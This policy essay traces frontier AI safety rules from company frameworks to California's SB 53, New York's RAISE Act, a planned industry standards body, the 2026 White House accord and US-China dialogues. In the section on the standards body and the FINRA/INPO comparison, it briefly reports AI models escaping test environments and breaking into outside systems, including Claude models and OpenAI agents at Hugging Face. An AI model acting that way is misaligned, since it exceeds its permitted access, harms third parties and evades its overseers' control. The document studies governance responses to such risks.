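California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it ignored smaller models and how people would use a system. He then asked a group of experts, led by two university scientists and the president of a think tank, to recommend a better approach.

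Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used their report for a much narrower bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists further concessions to opponents that year. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and TechNet and two other business associations opposed it unless lawmakers made more changes.

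The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects and comply with it. One subject is how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company still chooses the tests and the thresholds. Smaller companies with frontier models must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

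Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon copied much of it. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with lawmakers, and she signed those changes into law in March 2026.

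The amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's original text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. New York also created an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

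| Text | Whom it covers | Who sets the danger thresholds | Duty to hold back a model | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, if safeguards lag behind capabilities | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that agreed to them | Each company | Yes, if risks would stay intolerable | None | None |
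| EU code, 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Each company, with reasons given to the AI Office | Yes, until the company finds the risk acceptable | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
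| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; framework required above $500 million in revenue | Each company | No, unless its own framework says so | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Much the same as California | Each company | No, unless its own framework says so | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

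### Who contributed what

The method for tracing influence works fairly well here because the dates are clear and California's lawmakers acknowledge their source. In SB 53's opening findings, they write that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

METR's 2023 page also gives clues about who carried the idea into government. Its notes cite a press release about responsible scaling from a California state senator, almost certainly Wiener, and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, whose government later co-hosted the Seoul summit.

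In Europe, the chairs are the most likely people to have carried ideas from company frameworks into law. Bengio had called for regulation after the Seoul summit. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had co-written a survey with Schuett and others that found strong support among experts for capability tests and outside audits.

Some of the legal text came from government rather than from companies or evaluators. SB 53 defines a frontier model by "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. New York's original penalties may have come from SB 1047, though this is less certain. That bill would have fined a developer up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first offence and 30 per cent after that. For a model that cost $100 million to train, about the cheapest the bill covered, the maximum fines would have been $10 million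 and $30 million, the same as New York's original maximums. The match could be a coincidence, but New York also began with a $100 million computing-cost threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's borrowing from California is easier to prove. A finding in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a long Californian sentence about developers taking due care almost word for word, changing "but" to "and".

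Developers and evaluators supplied the central idea of linking capability tests to safeguards in a published policy. Developers had also routinely published a "system card" with each model, and SB 53 accepts these as transparency reports. Lawmakers added reporting deadlines, penalties and a ban on misleading statements about risk. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally, and protects employees who report dangers.

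Some of these additions started with other informal groups. Newsom's experts had recommended incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers. In June 2024 current and former AI company employees, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter complaining that companies had "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the letter when analysing SB 1047.

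The American laws weakened "response" more than any of METR's other four subjects. Companies had promised to stop when their safeguards fell behind, but California and New York only require them to say what they would do and then do it. METR had expected outsiders to demand more of companies than the companies demanded of themselves, and SB 1047's supporters tried to but failed.

Governments would probably have regulated these models without the companies' example. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act's systemic risk duties by December 2023, when few frameworks existed, and SB 1047 went well beyond most company policies. The frameworks mainly influenced what the laws required. They may also have made the American laws milder by giving lawmakers existing text that large developers could accept.

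### Rules the companies already met

A critic can fairly object that the companies wrote rules they already met. Anthropic told California's lawmakers much the same thing in support of SB 53, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. A duty that everyone already meets changes little at first, but it matters if it prevents backsliding. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could push companies to weaken their safety programmes.

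Five months later, in February 2026, Anthropic loosened its own policy, dropping the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

METR had foreseen the problem in 2023. It suggested that a developer might keep scaling without adequate safeguards if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But METR wanted such a developer to tell its employees, board and the authorities that scaling was no longer safe.

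SB 53 was in force by then, but it allows a company to change its framework like this if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, it may encourage cautious lawyers to promise less.

Defenders of SB 53 can point out that it at least prohibits a large developer in California from operating without a framework, concealing a serious incident from the state or misleading the public about whether it follows its policy. These duties are weaker than they sound, because a $1 million penalty is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework. They may also be temporary. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 aimed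 at limiting state AI laws.

The EU's minimum requirements are stricter. The code requires signatories to keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", and its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic signed the code, so if it released a model in Europe in that situation, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable. But it would be applying criteria it wrote itself, and the "state-of-the-art" standard might also weaken if every developer loosened its framework at once.

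### NIST's zero drafts

NIST, the US government's standards agency, is trying the opposite order. In a pilot that began in 2025, its staff collect suggestions from the public and write a preliminary text, called a "zero draft". They then give it to a private standards body, whose members revise it and publish it as a voluntary standard. Early topics include documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems.

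Independent experts wrote the EU code, and officials decided whether to accept it. NIST, by contrast, controls only the start of a zero draft, which then goes to a private standards body. That body's rules can add the openness and consensus that a small meeting of experts lacks, but this takes time, and NIST can't stop the body's members from weakening its text.

Zero drafts address a narrower problem than company frameworks. A standard on testing could help two laboratories get the same result from the same model, which they often can't do now, but it wouldn't set the result that should stop a release. It could still strengthen the laws. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so a finished standard would give California's attorney general something definite to compare those descriptions with.

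## Developers and governments negotiating AI standards in 2026

California, New York and the EU left each developer to set most of its own danger thresholds, so two developers could test for the same danger and reach different conclusions. During 2026 the largest American developers and the White House negotiated over common standards, including who would write them and whether the government would supervise the writers. Most of the negotiations were private. Companies and officials have confirmed parts of this account, but other parts rest on what unnamed people told journalists.

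### From the June order to a private plan

In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, deals largely with cybersecurity and includes a promise to work "collaboratively with the private sector". The final version requested access about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported.

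A month of access achieves little unless both sides know what officials will test for and what happens if they find something. The government and the developers spent the early summer negotiating these terms. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an announcement could come within a week. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad.

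By September the government had a framework for reviewing these models but had not published it. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, a coalition of advocates called for the framework to be published and for an open drafting process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret may be reasonable, since a developer could train a model to answer them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed a rule they haven't seen.

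Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, dates the proposal to 14 July. Hassabis thought the organisation could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), his model was FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

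OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun privately discussing an AI safety standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down and coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

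The companies had first wanted the government involved. The fullest account of what went wrong is Li's (李) *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. In Li's account, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI oversight. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says instead that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, but no official has given either on the record.

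If the account is right, the White House had asked the companies for their draft, a request that most informal channels lack. But it asked three companies for an industry consensus, and the two best-known opponents ran companies that were not among the three.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

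SAFA is best treated as a plan, since no first-hand confirmation of a launch seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI has confirmed the talks, and Hassabis's proposal is public. But the name, the timetable and the list of functions come from unnamed people, and Stan notes that her outlet had not independently verified them.

According to Li, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release
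- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify outside auditors.

Each of these would fill a gap in company frameworks. For example, a company may promise in its framework to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A standard could specify how many attempts the testers get, which tools the model can use, and whether the testers switch off its safeguards first.

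Standards need to define a reportable incident before they set a deadline for reporting one. By autumn Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. A developer could classify such a case as a safety incident or as a badly configured test. A common definition would let outsiders compare companies' records.

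Certification matters because a developer that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. SAFA could require auditors to show that they have the necessary skills and no financial stake in the result.

The working group had not decided which developers SAFA would cover. It did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA would write.

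The group also had not decided who would do the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add other testers. If SAFA ran these tests itself, it would do the same kind of work as the auditors it certified and might be tempted to certify fewer of them.

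Enforcement is the largest gap. Stan reports that the companies had not said what powers SAFA would have. What kind of organisation it would be depends on whether a company that failed a test would have to delay its model, have to publish the result or face no requirement.

The names suggest that the companies wanted someone politicians would listen to. They reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, as chief executive. Others considered for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Reports differ on how many of them the companies had approached. For science adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Because METR evaluates models for developers, Barnes would have to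 stay out of any decision about certifying METR.

### What gave FINRA and the nuclear institute their force

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, took its present form in 2007, when two older bodies merged their regulatory work. Its powers date back to a 1938 law. Brokers fund it through fees, and it writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. Described this way, the arrangement sounds similar to three AI companies founding SAFA.

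The important difference is that federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker it expels can't simply carry on without it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. A broker can appeal a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

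Judges have insisted on this supervision. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without such a review. If Congress gave SAFA the power to block a model, it would probably have to put SAFA under a government agency's supervision.

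The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had no comparable law behind it. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and a presidential commission urged the industry to police its own standards. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each nuclear plant a team that includes staff on loan from other plants, who know from experience where operators cut corners. INPO rates the plant and presents the ratings privately to the utilities' chief executives at a meeting.

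An executive whose plant gets a poor rating has to face colleagues with good reason to be angry, since an accident there could turn the public against their plants too. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. A poor rating can also cost money, because the utilities' shared insurer considers it when setting premiums.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, which took INPO much more seriously now that the government had closed the plant. The company's top executives soon left.

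| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, on the September 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Almost all firms that trade securities for the public, by law | All operators of commercial nuclear plants in the United States, by choice | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding it; wider membership is undecided |
| Who approves its rules | The SEC, for most rules | INPO itself | Nobody outside has a known role |
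| Who checks members | FINRA's own examiners | INPO staff and visitors from other plants | Undecided |
| Cost of failing | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | A poor rating, angry peers and higher insurance premiums | Unknown |
| Government power in the background | The SEC can overrule it | The NRC can shut a plant | No American agency can generally stop a release on safety grounds |

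SAFA's founders cite FINRA as a model, although SAFA lacks the law that makes FINRA work. INPO is the closer comparison, but two of its advantages would be hard to copy. First, utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so their engineers could tell each other about mistakes without their employers losing customers, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Second, nobody could open a nuclear plant without a federal licence, so INPO did not have to deal with newcomers who ignored it.

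AI developers share the utilities' fear of a common disaster. In July 2026, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. According to Li, the break-in made the talks more urgent, though it was one company's accident. A shared insurer could give SAFA some of the financial leverage that INPO has, but none of the reports mentions one.

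### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Meta and Nvidia had reportedly helped stall the earlier order.

The accord is two pages long and asks each company for four layers of control:

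- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

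The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The accord starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had taken a similar position, rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanting each company to answer for its own products. He praised the accord as "a significant positive step". The similarity suggests that Meta may have shaped the wording, but outsiders cannot show this without earlier drafts.

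The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, a job three of them had planned to give SAFA. It is unclear whether they will use SAFA for it. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

An outsider could check whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, but would find it much harder to check whether the auditor does anything useful, because the accord doesn't say what the auditor should measure or what result counts as a failure. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. A definition could eventually help decide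 which models a rule covers, but the accord applies to its six signatories because they signed it.

The White House added dates after meeting the companies on 3 December. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027 and would "aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date.

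Reuters also says that by the end of December the companies will announce a process for putting technical controls in place. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the White House's sentence, which commits the companies only to "a roadmap and timeline" by then. The controls themselves could come much later.

These dates make the accord easier to test than it was in September. On 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would also be informative. But the order of the deadlines is odd, because the auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards they would presumably use. "Minimum internal standards" could also mean one list shared by all six companies or six lists of different strictness.

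### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after that meeting, some of the same companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence at Buckingham Palace. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions in which participants developed the text. It published the principles on 4 December (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026).

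This channel was better connected than most, with participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, said the gathering would have been impossible without King Charles's power to bring people together. Another reason, according to Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, is that Britain has a long history in AI but isn't competing with the United States and China for the lead.

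The ten principles include prudence at the frontier of the technology, human responsibility when the stakes are highest, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Under others, AI should serve people and the environment, be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and widen access to good work and education. It would be hard to prove whether a company had followed most of these. For example, two developers could both claim to be prudent even if one released a model after a day of testing and the other waited six months.

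In a passage that comes closer to a rule, the Principles state, according to Infobae, that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement, and that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held responsible. Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help. The Principles leave it to others to design a test for this and set a limit. Engineers could put the model in a sealed network, give it a fixed amount of time and money, and count how many of the necessary steps it completes. They would then have to agree on how many steps are too many.

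According to Ditchley's announcement, reproduced in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the Principles were meant to set out human values and limits for judging future choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice. A drafting group could start with the steps he mentioned, which included naming who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and testing and monitoring systems as they change.

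The king said the Principles could never be the final word, and hoped people would "translate principle into practice". He and the other organisers can fairly say that a short statement of values took less than three months and that a technical standard would have taken far longer. The statement may also have kept companies in the talks that would have left over a specific number. But unlike the Principles, the accord has milestones that a journalist can check in January, though they are vague.

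### Objections to a body run by developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Economists call this danger capture, in which a body that should protect the public ends up serving the industry it regulates.

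Companies can capture a standards body without acting in bad faith. If the three largest heater manufacturers founded one, they might honestly think that only their own kind of test chamber was accurate, and that chamber could be too expensive for a small competitor. AI evaluations can favor large developers in the same way, because testing a powerful model takes computing power and specialists that they already have.

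Hassabis's reply is that funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract good technical staff and pay for computing. This is reasonable, since brokers fund FINRA and utilities fund INPO, but FINRA also has outside checks on the firms that fund it. The SEC approves its rules, and its board must have more public members than industry members. SAFA could adopt the same board requirement without help from Congress.

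The developers can also point out that they didn't choose to operate without a supervisor. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in June that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions" with broad outside input, and has since called on the government to set formal standards and create a regulator. This makes it less likely that SAFA is a scheme to avoid regulation, though a company can sincerely want a regulator and still prefer one that adopts its own draft.

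#### Open models and smaller firms

Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. For example, it might require every developer to be able to withdraw a model within an hour of discovering a serious danger. A company that runs its model on its own servers could do this easily, but one that publishes its model's weights could not, because copies would already be on thousands of other computers. The rule would have a real safety purpose, but it would also ban a competitor's business model.

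The working group would apparently leave most open developers out at first. This spares them the cost but gives them no say, and they may later have to follow standards that others wrote. It also leaves a safety gap, since a dangerous model threatens the public whether or not it came from a SAFA member. Open developers could take part in the drafting before the rules apply to them.

#### Antitrust law

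American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive does not automatically excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous.

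A later case is even closer to SAFA. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote no. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they were trying to influence governments, which the law generally permits. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that this did not protect them, because the people voting had an economic interest in the result and no official authority.

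SAFA's plan to write testing standards and Amodei's call to slow down raise different legal problems, even though the same companies support both. An agreement on how to test for a danger is fairly easy to defend, because it helps buyers compare products and leaves each company free to decide what to sell. An agreement to release models more slowly is much riskier, since it limits what competitors offer.

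The 2004 statute that came up in the NSS Labs case would give SAFA limited protection if its procedures were open and balanced enough, but it would not cover the participating companies. Supervision by a government agency would help more. Courts have sometimes held that antitrust law does not apply to conduct that the SEC actively supervises, although Congress would probably have to create a similar arrangement for AI. Companies are also largely free to ask the government jointly for a rule. The public-private body that the three developers first sought would therefore have been legally safer than the private one they turned to.

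#### Promises without penalties

A body that can't punish its members depends on their goodwill. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety promises from leading developers, and many other companies joined later. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had made some progress on security and on hiring people to attack their models, but less on publicly reporting what the models could do. It isn't clear how much of the progress was due to the promises.

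The signatories of the 2026 accord reply that they consider its controls critical "regardless of whether this is required". Some probably do. Companies that have just disclosed break-ins by their own models have commercial reasons to want better controls, and an outside auditor may notice if they neglect those controls. Their commitment will be tested when a control delays a profitable release while a rival is ahead.

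Existing laws could give a voluntary standard more force than its drafters intended. If a large developer wrote in its framework that it would meet SAFA's testing standard and then skipped the tests, California could seek a penalty under SB 53. A developer could avoid that risk by leaving SAFA out of its framework. The federal government could go further by buying only from companies that pass the tests, but the administration has not announced such a rule.

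A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing industry body, was more sceptical. In Li's summary, they said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about risk by creating a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. SAFA's founders could answer this criticism by publishing one complete test, with a pass mark, before they choose a chief executive.

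### Calls for governments to take over

On 22 September, two days before the SAFA report, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. Around the same time, Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. Stuart Russell, who leads an international association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles in December but said recent events showed companies could not go on deciding alone. He complained that developers were warning of existential risks while governments offered them tax breaks and data centres.

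Governments would bring the authority that SAFA lacks, but they would still need a technical text. A call for oversight doesn't specify how many hours a test should last, and an international body would need a source for that figure. A government regime could therefore use the developers' draft, if officials kept the power to change it and people outside the three companies helped write it. The American government seems unlikely to take the lead, since Trump has called warnings about AI's risks "hoaxes".

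Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee in late November that he wanted a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reported that he attended the palace launch with Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who runs his AI taskforce. An official like Ilott could carry a draft into government, though the Principles would first need definitions and tests. An agreement at the G20 would also need the support of China, a G20 member, but no Chinese company signed the White House accord or helped found SAFA.

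## Unofficial AI safety talks between the United States and China

Chinese and Western scientists have been signing joint statements on AI safety since 2023. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts twelve Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. Concordia has first-hand knowledge of these meetings, since its founder, Brian Tse, has signed one of the statements. The count does not measure what the dialogues achieved. Outsiders may have nothing to read from a dialogue held under the usual confidentiality rules, and most of what participants have published is too general for an official to apply.

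### The main channels

The best documented series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit headed by Fynn Heide, organises the series. Heide also co-wrote the 2023 advice on how to run such dialogues. The table uses IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* for the first four meetings and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) for the fifth.

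| Meeting | Date | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Bans on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice | September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds, proof of safety from developers, an international coordinating body and independent research funds |
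| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London | April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with stronger safeguards and better evaluation |

The organisers plan for the scientists' proposals to reach government and industry. In Beijing the scientists spent the second day presenting their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and in Shanghai they also presented their statement to officials and executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but doesn't name them and mentions no equivalent meeting in Washington.

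Some signatories work close to the people who adopt standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chaired the European committee on AI standards. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry. The lists up to 2025 show no signatory with a post in the American government.

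The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy run a narrower dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on the subject, so it began in about 2019. They discussed shared worries about cyberattacks and biological risks, and the chances of renewed official talks. This group is smaller and more private than IDAIS, so outsiders have less information to judge it by.

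NTI has a separate channel with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. In the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, the two organisations called for cooperative measures to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology.

### Which texts a government could use

In Venice the scientists declared AI safety a "global public good" in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A ministry can agree with that without changing what it does. Several other ideas in circulation are closer to a draft standard.

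#### Shared definitions

A glossary is the easiest text for governments to adopt, because accepting a definition doesn't commit them to doing anything. The Brookings and Tsinghua group has worked on one for AI terms, as CISAC did for nuclear security. AI experts need a glossary at least as much as nuclear experts do. Kimmel points out that when Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

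The two governments use different names for the subject. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry still called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so an expert and a Treasury official could agree to restrict "superintelligence" but mean quite different systems.

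#### Red lines with triggers

The Beijing red lines describe outcomes that nobody should allow, but an inspector couldn't apply them. For example, if a developer has a model write part of the code for training its successor, the red lines don't specify whether the model has "improved itself" or how much of the code it may write.

Six months later the Venice signatories proposed a way to apply the list. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model is near a red line. A developer would do only limited testing while its model stayed below the thresholds, but would have to submit a safety case if the model exceeded them. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. A government could require independent experts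 to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

This has the same structure as the recombinant DNA guidelines, with tiers and a duty for each, but the thresholds have no values. A drafting group would have to supply them, as in this invented example: "The warning level is one unaided break-in to a simulated hospital network in 20 attempts, and the red line is ten in 20." The Venice signatories admitted that scientists first needed to agree more closely on the risks and the red lines.

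#### Testing before release

Several governments and laboratories already accept that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia, has written a framework that requires such tests, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). People from both organisations that worked on the framework signed the Shanghai statement. President Trump's June order on early government access is a step in the same direction, though Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it never directly mentions testing.

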